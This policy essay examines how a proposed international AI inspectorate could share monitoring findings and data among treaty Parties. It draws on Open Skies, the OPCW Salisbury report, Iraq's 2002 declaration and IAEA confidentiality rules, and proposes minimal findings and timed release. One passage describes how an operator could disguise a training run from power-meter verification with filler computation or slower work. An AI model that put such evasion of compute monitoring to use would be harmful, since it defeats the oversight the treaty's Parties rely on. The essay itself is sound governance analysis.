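Those other Parties have a lot at stake because the draft permits, as a last resort, sabotage and military strikes against a state that is building superintelligence. The attacker must publish a statement that identifies the activities it is targeting, but only when the attack begins or "as soon as security permits". In an emergency, a country's neighbours might learn of the evidence against it only after the strike.

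A clause in Article XIII could let a result out without the Council's permission. It allows the Director-General to share detailed information with the Parties or the public if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction from advanced AI. But the article is about testing declared models, so the clause may not cover the discovery of a secret training run. A Director-General who used it would also risk being refused a second term, which either power could do alone. Recalling the Director-General apparently takes both powers, and a veto would come too late to undo publication.

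The duty to pass everything on creates a problem for informants. The draft promises to protect whistleblowers' identities unless revealing them is strictly necessary. But if an engineer reported a secret Chinese data centre to the technical body, that body would have to pass the information to China. Japan would face the same problem if it shared satellite pictures of the site. The draft does not settle which rule prevails, so informants have good reason to stay away until it does. In another version of the text, on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a related book, an international agency interviews AI researchers, a task the 2025 draft gives to the United States and China. The resulting reports still go to the Executive Council.

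### Aerial photographs for every member

The *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992) allowed its members to fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photograph what they saw. It took effect in 2002 and eventually had 34 members, including the United States and Russia. Like the test-ban treaty, it gave every member a right to the data, although members had to request it.

The treaty made the pictures hard to tamper with. The crew could not transmit anything during the flight. Afterwards, officials sealed the film with both countries present, and whichever country developed it had to let the other watch. Both kept a copy. Any other member could then buy a copy from the country that had made the flight, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019), which advises the US Congress.

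This was most valuable to countries without satellites. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, counts more than 1,500 flights and describes them as an independent source of intelligence for small and medium-sized European states. The pictures were also easier to use in public. FIIA's *Turbulence in arms control* points out that governments seldom show satellite images because they want to hide how good their satellites are. Open Skies images revealed no secret capabilities, because the treaty limited the cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres and required every sensor to be commercially available to all members. Members made 22 flights over Russia during the first phase of the war in Ukraine.

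To request photographs, a government had to specify the flight, date and sensor and notify the country photographed. The drawback was that this country would then know who was interested in it and in which area. A small Party to an AI agreement might hesitate to send such a notice to China or the United States. Automatic distribution would remove the need for one because every Party would receive the data, interested or not.

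The United States and Russia both eventually left the Open Skies Treaty, and both complained about who received the images. In May 2020 the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, said Russia appeared to be using them to plan precision strikes on infrastructure in the United States and Europe, The Moscow Times (2020) reported. He also accused Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad. The United States withdrew that November.

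Russia now worried that America's allies would photograph Russian territory and pass the pictures to Washington. Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* describes how Moscow demanded legally binding promises that they would not do this and would keep allowing flights over US bases in Europe. On 22 December 2020, Russia gave the other members until the new year to agree. Sixteen European states rejected the ultimatum but offered to keep talking. Russia left a year later. The other 32 members kept the treaty going, but nearly a third of all flights had been over Russia and its ally Belarus.

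Equal distribution was only one cause of each departure. Relations between the two countries were already poor, and Russia said for months that it might reconsider its departure if the United States came back. But an AI agreement could raise both complaints. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft requires every Party to register the location and number of its AI chips and update the list every 90 days. Since the same draft permits strikes on AI hardware, the register would also serve as a target list. And if one power left the agreement, its allies would still receive the other's data. The Parties could agree not to pass it on, but they would have no reliable way to check.

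### The Salisbury report

In 2018 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) gave its members and the public different versions of a report on a poisoning in the English city of Salisbury. On 4 March that year, a nerve agent had poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal, his daughter Yulia and a police officer, Nicholas Bailey. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement, and asked the OPCW to identify the chemical independently.

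Inspectors took blood from the three victims and samples from contaminated places, and sent them to laboratories that the organisation had approved. OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), published on 12 April, confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and added that it was very pure. The summary did not give the chemical's name or structure, which were in a classified report available to all member states, including Russia. Later that year, the organisation again published a summary and gave member states a classified report, this time on the poisoning of Charlie Rowley, who had a small bottle of the chemical at home. In that summary, the OPCW (2018) said it could not tell whether the two poisonings involved the same batch.

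The public therefore got the conclusion within six weeks of the attack, and governments got the chemical details they needed to check it. The OPCW sent the report to every member and published the summary at Britain's request, not automatically. A country that invites inspectors because it has been attacked wants their results known, but one whose own data centre is under suspicion would probably not ask for their release, so an AI agreement would have to require release whatever the host wanted.

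### Iraq's weapons declaration

In December 2002, members of the UN Security Council agreed to distribute Iraq's weapons declaration equally, but abandoned the agreement within days. The Council had ordered Iraq to declare all its nuclear, chemical, biological and missile programmes. On 7 December Iraq handed over 11,807 pages, plus supplements and computer disks.

The Council has five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China) and ten elected ones. The day before the handover, they had all agreed to wait while UN experts removed anything that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. All 15 members would then receive copies at the same time, according to MEED's *Ignoring UN protests, US takes control of Iraqi dossier* (2002). The screening would have taken seven to ten days.

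The United States decided that same evening not to wait. Preston (2002) reported in the New York Times that Colin Powell, the secretary of state, spent the weekend telephoning officials in Colombia, which held the Council's presidency that month. Days earlier, Powell had announced a large increase in military aid to Colombia. A Colombian diplomat later acknowledged that accepting the American plan had been a "political decision". On Sunday night the Colombian ambassador announced that members "with the expertise to assess the risk of proliferation" could see the declaration at once. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. to get uncensored copy of Iraq declaration*, UN officials said only the five permanent members qualified.

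There were serious reasons for treating the two groups differently. The permanent members already had nuclear weapons, so they would learn little from bomb designs. The elected members had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire such weapons, and an American official feared that a leak would show the world what Iraq still needed to buy. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Few to See Full Iraqi Report*, ElBaradei, who already headed the IAEA, had resisted giving anyone the nuclear section because he feared other countries would use it as a primer. Iraq's foreign minister had also warned the Council that publishing the technical details would be dangerous. The United States also argued that five governments could analyse 12,000 pages faster than the inspectors alone.

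Syria, an elected member, objected that the decision broke with the way the Council worked. Diplomats told Inter Press Service, a news agency, that it also violated the Council's own resolution on the inspections. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, found the substance of the decision acceptable but said "the approach, style and the form was wrong", according to The Irish Times' *Annan unhappy with handling of Iraq dossier*.

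The Council met to discuss the declaration on 19 December. The elected members had received their version only a day or so earlier, and it had about 3,000 pages, a quarter of the original, RFE/RL (2002) reported. UN News' *Security Council decides to hold further talks on Iraqi arms dossier* (2002) quotes the American ambassador, who called the declaration's omissions a further "material breach" of Iraq's obligations. It also quotes Syria's ambassador, who attended but did not take part because Syria could not evaluate a text it had not seen in full. A Council resolution needs nine votes, so the permanent members cannot pass one without at least four elected members. The elected members were being asked to judge the American accusation without most of the declaration.

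Withholding the full text from the ten elected members did not keep it secret. On 17 December the Berlin newspaper Die Tageszeitung said it had obtained part of the unedited declaration, including a list of foreign companies that had supplied Iraq. The Independent's *Leaked report says German and US firms supplied arms to Saddam* put the number at 150, some of them American, British and French. *Germany Was “Key Supplier” of Saddam Supplier* (Hooper and Goldenberg, 2002) reported that 80 were German. The permanent members had held the full text for about a week, but the leak does not prove that one of them was careless, because the source may equally have been Iraq or someone at the inspectorates.

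The reasons for withholding the companies' names were different from those for withholding the bomb designs. Some suppliers may have been innocent. A spokesman for the inspectors asked whether a firm should be blamed if it "thought they were selling a fermenter to a beer company" (Los Angeles Times' *Iraq List Censored to Protect the Innocent and the Helpful*). Others had helped earlier inspectors on condition of anonymity. But keeping the names from the elected members also spared several permanent members embarrassment about their own companies. There is no evidence that this was the motive, and the inspectors had their own grounds for the cuts. Still, an outsider who saw only the edited version could not have told whether the names were removed to protect suppliers or to spare the permanent members embarrassment.

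An AI inspectorate could avoid some of these problems by sending material to every recipient itself. In 2002 the United States copied Iraq's weapons declaration for the other four permanent members of the Security Council, who had to trust that nothing was missing. A cryptographic commitment to the full document, published on the day the document arrived, would let each recipient confirm that its copy was complete. The treaty should also include the rule of equal distribution. The Security Council had only an understanding, which one government undid by persuading the country that held the presidency.

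### Release to the public

Governments that receive a result can still keep it from their citizens. All five permanent members had the list of Iraq's suppliers, but German voters learned about their country's companies through a leak to a newspaper, which would have been unnecessary if the inspectors had published the names. In *Iraqi Report Could Prove Damaging to Germany* (2002), DW expected the news to reignite a political argument about Germany's role in a possible war.

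Publication would also help courts. A company that trained a model above the limit would usually be under the jurisdiction of a government with reasons to protect it, perhaps because the model was useful to that government's armed forces. Customers, shareholders or a rival company might sue or press for a prosecution, but they could do little if the finding were classified.

Scientists are the third group that only publication reliably reaches. In the Lop Nur dispute, the Norwegian specialists' analysis made it harder for either side to overstate its case. If an AI inspectorate published its readings, university researchers could do similar work for Parties that had no analysts of their own. But published data may not be enough to settle a dispute. The dispute over Iraq's declaration was mostly about what it left out, and a voter who read all 12,000 pages could not have learned from them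 whether the missing weapons existed.

Publication, however, also gives the material to criminals and to governments outside the agreement, which weakens a reason to join. A government that wants to know what its rivals are training would have to open its own sites to inspection if only Parties received the results, but it could read published results without doing so.

Mistakes are also harder to correct once they are public. Suppose the inspectorate announced the 10 million unexplained chip-hours and found a faulty meter a week later. It could send every Party a correction within minutes, and their analysts would understand it. But the company that ran the site might already have lost customers, and some people would assume the inspectorate had been pressured into the correction. Publication could also discourage sources. The companies that helped inspectors in Iraq on condition of anonymity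 might have refused if they had expected to be named publicly.

### Silence and leaks compared

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how the number of recipients affects both suppression and leaks. Suppose one recipient has broken the rules and will not admit it, and each of the others has a 20 per cent chance of disclosing the result. Suppose also that every government lets 50 people see the material, and each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it each year. Assume all these chances are independent.

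| Recipients | Chance that a government reveals the violation | People with access | Chance of a leak within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 20% | 100 | 1% |
| Five states | 59% | 250 | 2.5% |
| 34 Parties, as under Open Skies | Over 99% | 1,700 | 16% |
| 180 Parties, about as many as have signed the test ban | Over 99% | 9,000 | 59% |
| The public | Already public | Everyone | Already public |

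The first few dozen recipients provide most of the protection against suppression. Each recipient after that raises the risk of a leak but makes suppression only slightly harder.

Assuming that states decide independently overstates the advantage of larger groups. Allies often follow one government's lead, as the 16 European states did when they rejected Russia's ultimatum together. If the 33 innocent Parties behaved like four blocs, the chance that at least one spoke up would fall from over 99 per cent to 59 per cent, the same as for four separate states. A group of five countries from different alliances could therefore do as well as a much larger one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft allows for new Council members, so its two powers could admit a few states that have their own reasons to speak up. The countries left out would still have to rely on the group's account,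 as the elected members of the Security Council did in 2002.

The number of governments receiving the data is also a poor guide to how many people can read it. Two large intelligence services might each give 1,000 analysts access. At the same rate of leaking, the chance of a leak within a year would be 18 per cent, slightly more than for 34 governments with 50 readers each. Limiting the number of readers in each country could therefore matter more than limiting the number of countries. Hacking is a separate risk. Hackers need only one badly protected network, so adding small states with weak security could raise this risk a great deal.

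The harm a leak does depends on what is leaked. Leaking the finding that a site has 10 million unexplained chip-hours would embarrass the host government, but the inspectorate might have published that finding anyway. Leaking the site's detailed logs could do lasting damage to a company that had broken no rules. So there is a good case for sending findings to every Party, and often to the public, even if the agreement restricts the underlying data to a smaller group. That group should include at least a few governments that are neither under suspicion nor allied with the suspected state, because the other Parties will depend on them to notice when a finding does not match the data.

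## Confidentiality duties and what AI monitoring data would reveal

The rules of the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate (the OPCW) forbid their inspectors to release most of what they learn. Unlike the test-ban sensors, these inspectors work inside plants that belong to governments or companies, as an AI inspectorate's inspectors would.

### The IAEA's duty of secrecy

The IAEA signs a safeguards agreement with each state it inspects. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972) sets out the standard terms. Paragraph 5 requires the agency to "take every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and bars it from telling any state, organisation or person anything it learns through inspections.

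Paragraph 5 allows only narrow exceptions. The agency may give specific information to its Board of Governors, and to staff who need it for their work, but only as far as its task requires. It may publish summaries of the nuclear material under inspection if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree, so an inspected state can veto even the publication of totals. Automatic release reverses paragraph 5's default, which is to keep information confidential unless somebody decides to release it.

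Other paragraphs limit what information the agency receives. The agency may ask only for the minimum it needs. A state can insist that inspectors study sensitive design drawings on its own premises, so that no copy leaves the country. Under paragraph 14, a state may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use that its treaty commitments allow, such as fuelling a submarine. It must keep the agency informed of the total quantity withdrawn, but the agency receives no classified information about the activity.

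An AI agreement could adopt these terms and have inspectors read a developer's code at the data centre without taking a copy. A release rule could not expose the code, because the inspectorate would not have it, but the other Parties would have to rely on the inspectors' account of what they had read.

### The chemical weapons rules

OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* sets out the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on secrecy. Information is confidential if the state it came from says so, and the Director-General can classify other information. The organisation may release general information if its member states decide to, and anything else if the state concerned consents. It may release classified material only through procedures that the members have approved.

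Inspectors may not record information they come across by chance that is unrelated to the convention. They sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave the organisation. The organisation must notify a state at least 30 days before it clears an employee to see confidential information about that state. Photographs and plans that inspectors need for only one site can stay locked up there.

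The annex does contain a modest rule of equal distribution. The OPCW must routinely give all members the data they need "to be assured of the continued compliance" of the others, including states' declarations and general reports on verification results. Inspection reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance, and the staff must, if necessary, make them less sensitive before anyone outside the Secretariat and the inspected state sees them.

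An AI agreement that adopted either set of duties unchanged would make it illegal to release raw monitoring data automatically. Its drafters could write different duties, but governments and companies used to the existing ones would probably ask for similar ones.

### Confidential reports in the press

The IAEA sends confidential reports on Iran to its member states, and journalists often obtain them within hours. The agency circulated its latest report on 13 November 2026. Liechtenstein's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), written for the Associated Press, and Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) both quoted from it that day. The previous report reached the press in June, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says its unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026), and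 Newsday covered the one before that.

Iran has repeatedly complained about how the IAEA handles confidential information. Its ambassador in Vienna threatened legal action over one leak (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*). Its mission there also protested that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, had violated the safeguards agreement by speaking publicly about where Iran kept its nuclear material (IMNA's *Iran Protests Grossi’s Disclosure of Sensitive Nuclear Information*). In September 2026 Iran alleged that earlier breaches had helped saboteurs attack inspected sites, according to the state news agency IRNA (*Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage*, 2026). Grossi has also accused Iran of breaching the IAEA's confidentiality. Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025) reports the IAEA's statement that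 it had "conclusive evidence" of Iranian authorities collecting and studying its confidential documents.

Restricting a report can also leave the public with only one side of an argument. On 31 May 2025 the IAEA sent its members a confidential report on Iran. Three days later it received Iran's reply and, at Iran's request, put it into general distribution as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). In it, Iran responds to the report section by section and complains that nine of the report's 22 pages concern four suspected sites. The public could therefore read Iran's defence in an official document while the report itself was still confidential.

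The 2026 stories quoted the agency's conclusions and Iran's letters but contained no inspectors' measurements or camera footage, which far fewer people see. So confidentiality does little to keep a finding secret once every member has it, but the leaks do not show that the underlying data are as likely to leak.

### What each kind of AI data would reveal

Under OPCW (2008) guidance, the sensitivity of information depends on the damage its disclosure could do and the selective advantage it could give to whoever obtains it. The table applies the same two criteria to an AI inspectorate's records.

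| Data | What a rival government would learn | What a competing company would learn | What a criminal would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and locations | National computing capacity, and where to strike it | How fast the developer is expanding | Where to steal chips |
| Power use and volume of network traffic | When large training runs start and end, and their rough size | The developer's schedule and costs | When an outage would hurt most, which helps an extortionist |
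| Workload logs | Which projects have priority, perhaps including military ones | Which experiments the developer repeated or abandoned | Which accounts and software to attack |
| Training code and data | How to build a similar model | Methods that took years to develop | Personal data and flaws in the software |
| Model checkpoints (copies saved during training) | The model itself | The model itself | The model itself, with safeguards that a thief may be able to remove |
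| Results of dangerous-capability tests | What the model could contribute to cyberattacks or weapons | How far ahead the developer is | Which model is worth stealing, and possibly how to misuse it |

The harm from a leak increases down the first five rows. A government can move some chips after a leak, at great expense, but nobody can take back a stolen checkpoint. Test results are harder to rank. A statement that a model failed a safety test on biological weapons reveals little, but the full record might contain the instructions the model gave.

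Network data can belong in two rows. Traffic volume shows only how busy the chips are, but the network taps that Baker and colleagues describe would intercept the data that chips exchange, including the programs they run. In one common training method, each chip holds part of the model and sends it to the others when they need it, so a complete recording of the traffic could contain the model. Baker and colleagues want trusted devices to analyse such data confidentially, and warn that careless verification could expose secrets and slow innovation.

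### A training run read from a power meter

Power readings look harmless beside checkpoints, but they reveal a good deal when combined with a count of the chips. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second in the number format commonly used for training. If they work at 40 per cent of that peak, one day's output is:

10,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP

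Suppose the inspectorate publishes the site's power use, which shows nine days of steady, near-full load followed by a sharp drop. An outsider could infer a training run of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The estimate depends on four assumptions:

- The outsider knows how many chips the site has and of what type, which a published register would show.
- All the chips worked on the same run.
- They ran at 40 per cent of peak speed. At 30 per cent the total would be 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and at 50 per cent it would be 3.8 × 10^24.
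- The load was training. Work for customers usually rises and falls with demand, but a company can also fill quiet hours with other jobs.

The developer might also have used a less precise number format, which could double the total because the chip runs twice as fast in that format. A rival would still know the size of the run to within a factor of about two, without espionage.

A competitor could also estimate the run's cost and the model's size. Nine days on 10,000 chips is 2.16 million chip-hours, or about $4.3 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text, and a well-known rule of thumb recommends about 20 tokens per parameter. Combined with the size of the run, these figures suggest a model with 160 billion parameters trained on 3.2 trillion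 tokens. Many developers depart from that ratio, so this estimate is much less certain than the estimate of the run's size. The competitor could also use the date the load dropped to guess when a new model might appear.

The run would be legal under the 10^25 FLOP limit used in the earlier examples, because it used less than a third of the maximum. The other Parties needed to know only that it was below the limit, and the trace would have revealed much more to them and everyone else. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP, the same run would be three times the limit, and the Parties would have good reason to want the trace.

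An operator who wanted to hide a run could run useless calculations between jobs to keep the load constant, or slow the work down. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to tell what chips are doing from power use alone when a determined state is trying to deceive the verifier, though temporary access to the code might make it feasible. Honest developers have no reason to disguise their power use, so published readings could reveal more about them than about developers who break the rules.

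### When inspection endangers the inspected state

States fear for their own security as well as their companies' secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the openness needed to prove compliance can make a state easier to defeat. They call this the transparency–security trade-off and model it mathematically.

In the model, one state may secretly build weapons and another tries to catch it. A deal spares both the cost of an arms race. The saving, S, is the most that the monitoring state can offer in return for restraint. In each period a secret programme costs k and succeeds with probability λ (lambda). Success is worth G more to the cheat than being caught. If the programme has not yet succeeded, monitoring exposes it with probability τ (tau). Leaving out the model's discount for future gains, cheating does not pay if:

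[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward the cheating state would lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. That chance includes the case where the programme succeeds, because the other state then finds out too. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost. With the invented values λ = 0.1, S = 2, G = 10 and k = 0.2, monitoring must expose at least a third of the attempts that have not yet succeeded. If success were worth twice as much, monitoring would have to expose 89 per cent.

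This sets a minimum level of openness, but there is also a maximum. Inspectors looking for banned weapons may also see weak defences and useful targets. Above some level of openness, the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting this knowledge than by keeping the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, the two states cannot reach an agreement, even though both would be better off with one.

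The most striking of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 (though it hoped to resume them once sanctions ended) but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid the weapons work also protected Saddam Hussein, and the palaces large enough to conceal a laboratory were his homes. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. US officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

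Democracies have had similar worries. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces, which would have needed inspectors. Britain resisted inspections partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, which a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the 1980s the United States proposed anytime, anywhere inspections of Soviet missile sites, then decided it could not accept the same inspections at home. The negotiators reached agreement on intermediate-range missiles after settling for much narrower inspections. These included a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

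Coe and Vaynman chose their cases to cover different periods and weapons, so the cases do not show how often the trade-off decides the outcome. They do show that a state with no active weapons programme can have strong reasons to keep inspectors out. Vaynman's later book argues that domestic politics matters too, because changes of leadership or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

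AI would probably be one of the harder cases. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be severe when the restricted activity looks like ordinary civilian work, can happen quickly at many sites, and takes place in buildings that hold other secrets. The same chips in a data centre can train a commercial chatbot one week and a defence ministry's model the next.

They suggest solving this with a third-party monitor that sees everything and reveals only whether the state has complied. But they say states might not trust the monitor, because it might be biased and keep quiet about cheating, or a rival's spies might infiltrate it. Automatically releasing findings would help with the suppression problem. Sending raw monitoring data to every Party would make the spying problem much worse, because the rival would be entitled to data it would otherwise have to steal.

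### Why governments share secrets with bodies that keep them

An inspectorate also depends on what governments tell it about one another, particularly when it is looking for a secret site. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson describe a "disclosure dilemma" facing a government that knows another state has broken the rules. The government would like to expose the violation, but doing so may reveal how it found out. The violator can then change its telephones, move its equipment or arrest the informant.

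Governments have often withheld intelligence about wrongdoing by others. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan was misleading it about a secret nuclear weapons programme, and knew that publicity would help other countries respond, but did not publish them. In the 1990s it helped set up and pay for the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, but then withheld intelligence that linked senior leaders to atrocities. After the United States published its photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, the CIA concluded that the disclosures had damaged its ability to collect intelligence.

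Companies' secrets create the same dilemma. In 1998, Brazil accused Canada of illegally subsidising its aircraft industry, and Canada withheld much of the information that could have helped its defence. Similarly, a state may refuse to release an AI company's logs even though it is innocent.

In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue that international organisations can help by using a government's evidence to investigate while letting few others see it. To test this, they collected data on intelligence that states had given to the IAEA and examined every known case of nuclear proliferation. They found that stronger protection for intelligence at the agency led to more sharing and fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

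The finding fits what practitioners report, although other changes at the IAEA may explain part of it. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012) describes how the agency shifted its attention from routine inspections to searching for clandestine work after the 1991 Gulf War. It may have received more tips partly because it had begun to want them. Hibbs still expected governments to cooperate only if they trusted the agency to handle their information properly. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) likewise concluded that sharing intelligence is risky for both intelligence services and inspectorates but critical to effective verification.

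Hibbs was writing about an Iranian document that the Associated Press published in November 2012. It contained calculations of a nuclear weapon's yield, and the AP said officials of a country critical of Iran's programme had leaked it. Hibbs thought the IAEA had probably already seen the document and debated whether it was genuine. The leak gave Iran's ambassador an opening to accuse Western countries of turning the agency into an arm of their intelligence services.

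### Likely effects on consent and tips

Nobody has tried full release at an inspectorate that works inside sensitive sites, so its effects can only be inferred. A government that expected every Party to receive its companies' logs could refuse to join, or it could join but bargain for fewer sensors. It could also move its most valuable work to undeclared sites, even if that work was legal. The inspectorate would then spend its time investigating secret data centres that were within the limits.

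A state can also withdraw its consent later. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites. Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) cites security concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks as the reasons. Shortly before the bombing, Iran had told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due there on the day the strikes began, and 17 months later Iran had still not let them in. The bombing damaged cooperation far more than any leak did, but a government that fears another attack will consider any release of site locations dangerous. Liechtenstein reported that Iran wrote to the agency in November 2026 about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency's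 work must remain confidential.

The effect on tips could be larger still. Suppose three governments know of a secret data centre, and each has a 30 per cent chance of telling an inspectorate that keeps their evidence confidential. If they decide independently, the inspectorate has a 66 per cent chance of hearing from at least one. If full release cut each government's chance of telling to 5 per cent, the inspectorate's chance would fall to 14 per cent. These numbers are invented, but some fall is very likely, because the violator would also receive the evidence.

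Governments that still came forward might first remove more detail from what they shared. Hibbs notes that states already degrade photographs before giving them to the IAEA, which makes the images harder to authenticate. Employees of AI companies would have even more to lose than governments, so Baker and colleagues propose that whistleblowers report privately.

Publishing findings can do harm even when it reveals no secret method. In *The Spotlight’s Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that exposing violations can weaken a set of rules, because other states learn how common cheating is and feel more threatened by it. If an inspectorate released every finding, law-abiding Parties could conclude that they were foolish to comply.

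### What secrecy does not need to cover

Some of the information in the table is hard to hide. Satellites can photograph large data centres, and Baker and colleagues list satellite images and open sources as supplements to their six layers of verification. Governments have also disclosed more sensitive information. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker points out that nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. These points answer much of the objection to sharing data centre locations and, less completely, chip counts. They don't address the objection to sharing logs, code or checkpoints, which can't be photographed by satellite.

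Secrecy can also protect a violator. Under the OPCW's annex, a state decides which of its information is confidential, although it must still demonstrate that it is complying. If the host of the site with 10 million unexplained chip-hours said they were used for a classified military project, an inspectorate with the same rule might have to keep the explanation, and perhaps the gap itself, from the other Parties. The IAEA's paragraph 14 suggests a stricter approach, in which the host could keep the project's purpose secret but would have to declare how many chip-hours it used. The declaration would still not prove that the project stayed below the limit, so inspectors would need some way to check its size.

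Staff also have an incentive to stay silent. When the OPCW evaluates employees, it must pay specific attention to their record of protecting confidential information, and in serious cases an employee who reveals too much can lose immunity from prosecution. The annex sets no penalty for excessive secrecy. An official who wanted to suppress a finding could claim to be acting out of caution, and colleagues would have little reason to object.

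Secret evidence is also less convincing. In its reply of June 2025, Iran complained that the IAEA relied on photographs and documents from Israel and had raised new accusations without showing Iran any supporting documents. Iran had an obvious interest in saying this, but outsiders could not judge the complaint without seeing the evidence. Carnegie and Carson acknowledge a related drawback of letting governments share intelligence confidentially: those with good intelligence choose what to share, which gives them subtle influence over whom the organisation investigates. An AI inspectorate that relied on confidential American tips would learn a great deal about China and very little about the United States.

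Finally, a duty to protect secrets need not cover the fact that a state has broken the rules. The IAEA's standard agreement requires inspectors to state their technical conclusion as the amount of material unaccounted for over a given period, with the limits of accuracy. The AI equivalent would be the number of unexplained chip-hours at a site, which reveals nothing about a model's design. Under paragraph 19 of the agreement, the Board may report to all members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly, without the inspected state's consent, if it finds that the agency cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons.

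But the Board "may" report and does not have to, so a powerful state can still lobby Board members to keep quiet. An AI agreement could avoid this by requiring the monthly release of unexplained chip-hours suggested earlier, while keeping paragraph 5's protection for designs, logs and code.

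## Releasing findings without releasing secrets

Every Party could see from a monthly figure for unexplained chip-hours that something was wrong at a site, without learning what the developer was building there. An AI agreement could treat inspectors' reports similarly, releasing the conclusion almost at once and the evidence after an independent reviewer had removed the secrets. Cryptography could show whether anyone had changed the report in between.

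### Minimal findings

A minimal finding states only whether a site exceeded the limit, where and when. It might read, "A training run at site 114 exceeded the limit between 3 and 11 March." A rival would learn much less from this sentence than from the site's power readings, which can reveal the rough size and cost of a run. Inspectors could write the finding after reading the developer's logs on the premises, without taking a copy. If the location were sensitive, the inspectorate could give the Parties, but not the public, the list that matches site numbers to places.

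A yes-or-no answer misleads people when the true value is close to the limit. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had read the private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the company might plausibly have passed two overall. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

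An inspectorate would have the same difficulty with a run it estimated at 9.7 × 10^23 FLOP under a limit of 10^24. If the estimate could be wrong by 20 per cent, the run might be as large as 1.16 × 10^24 FLOP, so "not exceeded" would be the best guess but could easily be wrong. The agreement should therefore allow a third answer, "too close to tell", and require inspectors to give it whenever the limit falls within their margin of error.

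Several minimal findings can also reveal a secret when combined. Suppose a Party could ask whether a run had exceeded any size it chose. If the run was between 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP, the Party could halve the range (on a logarithmic scale) with each question, and would know the size to within about 10 per cent after seven questions. Parties should therefore be able to ask only about the limit in the agreement.

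Even a clear answer to a permitted question leaves the other Parties with one sentence that they cannot check. The accused government will probably deny it, and the other Parties will have to decide whom to believe. To decide, they need the evidence, which contains most of the secrets.

### Timed release

One way to share the evidence is to send every Party the full report on a fixed date, after the inspected state has had a chance to ask for redactions. The periods below are only examples.

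1. The inspectors finish the report and send it to the inspected state and to a panel of independent reviewers.
2. The state has five days to mark the passages it wants removed and give a reason for each.
3. The reviewers have five more days to decide. They can refuse, remove the passage, or replace an exact figure with a range.
4. On the tenth day, software sends the report to every Party without the passages that the reviewers agreed to remove. Any passage they have not ruled on stays in.

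The head of the Secretariat would have no say in this process, whereas the test-ban treaty lets the Director-General incorporate the inspected state's changes into the report. The minimal finding would be released separately after 48 hours, with the state's comments. The reviewers would have no power over it, because a government could otherwise claim that the violation itself was a military secret.

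The default in step 4 matters because it determines who gains from delay. Suppose a government objects to all 600 passages of a report, and each objection takes the panel 20 minutes. Working ten hours a day for five days, the panel would get through 150. If undecided passages stayed secret, the government would have suppressed the other 450 just by objecting to them. If they stay in the report, the government has a reason to object only to what matters and to put the most sensitive passages first. However, a real secret may get out if the panel runs out of time. A cap on the number of objections would reduce that risk.

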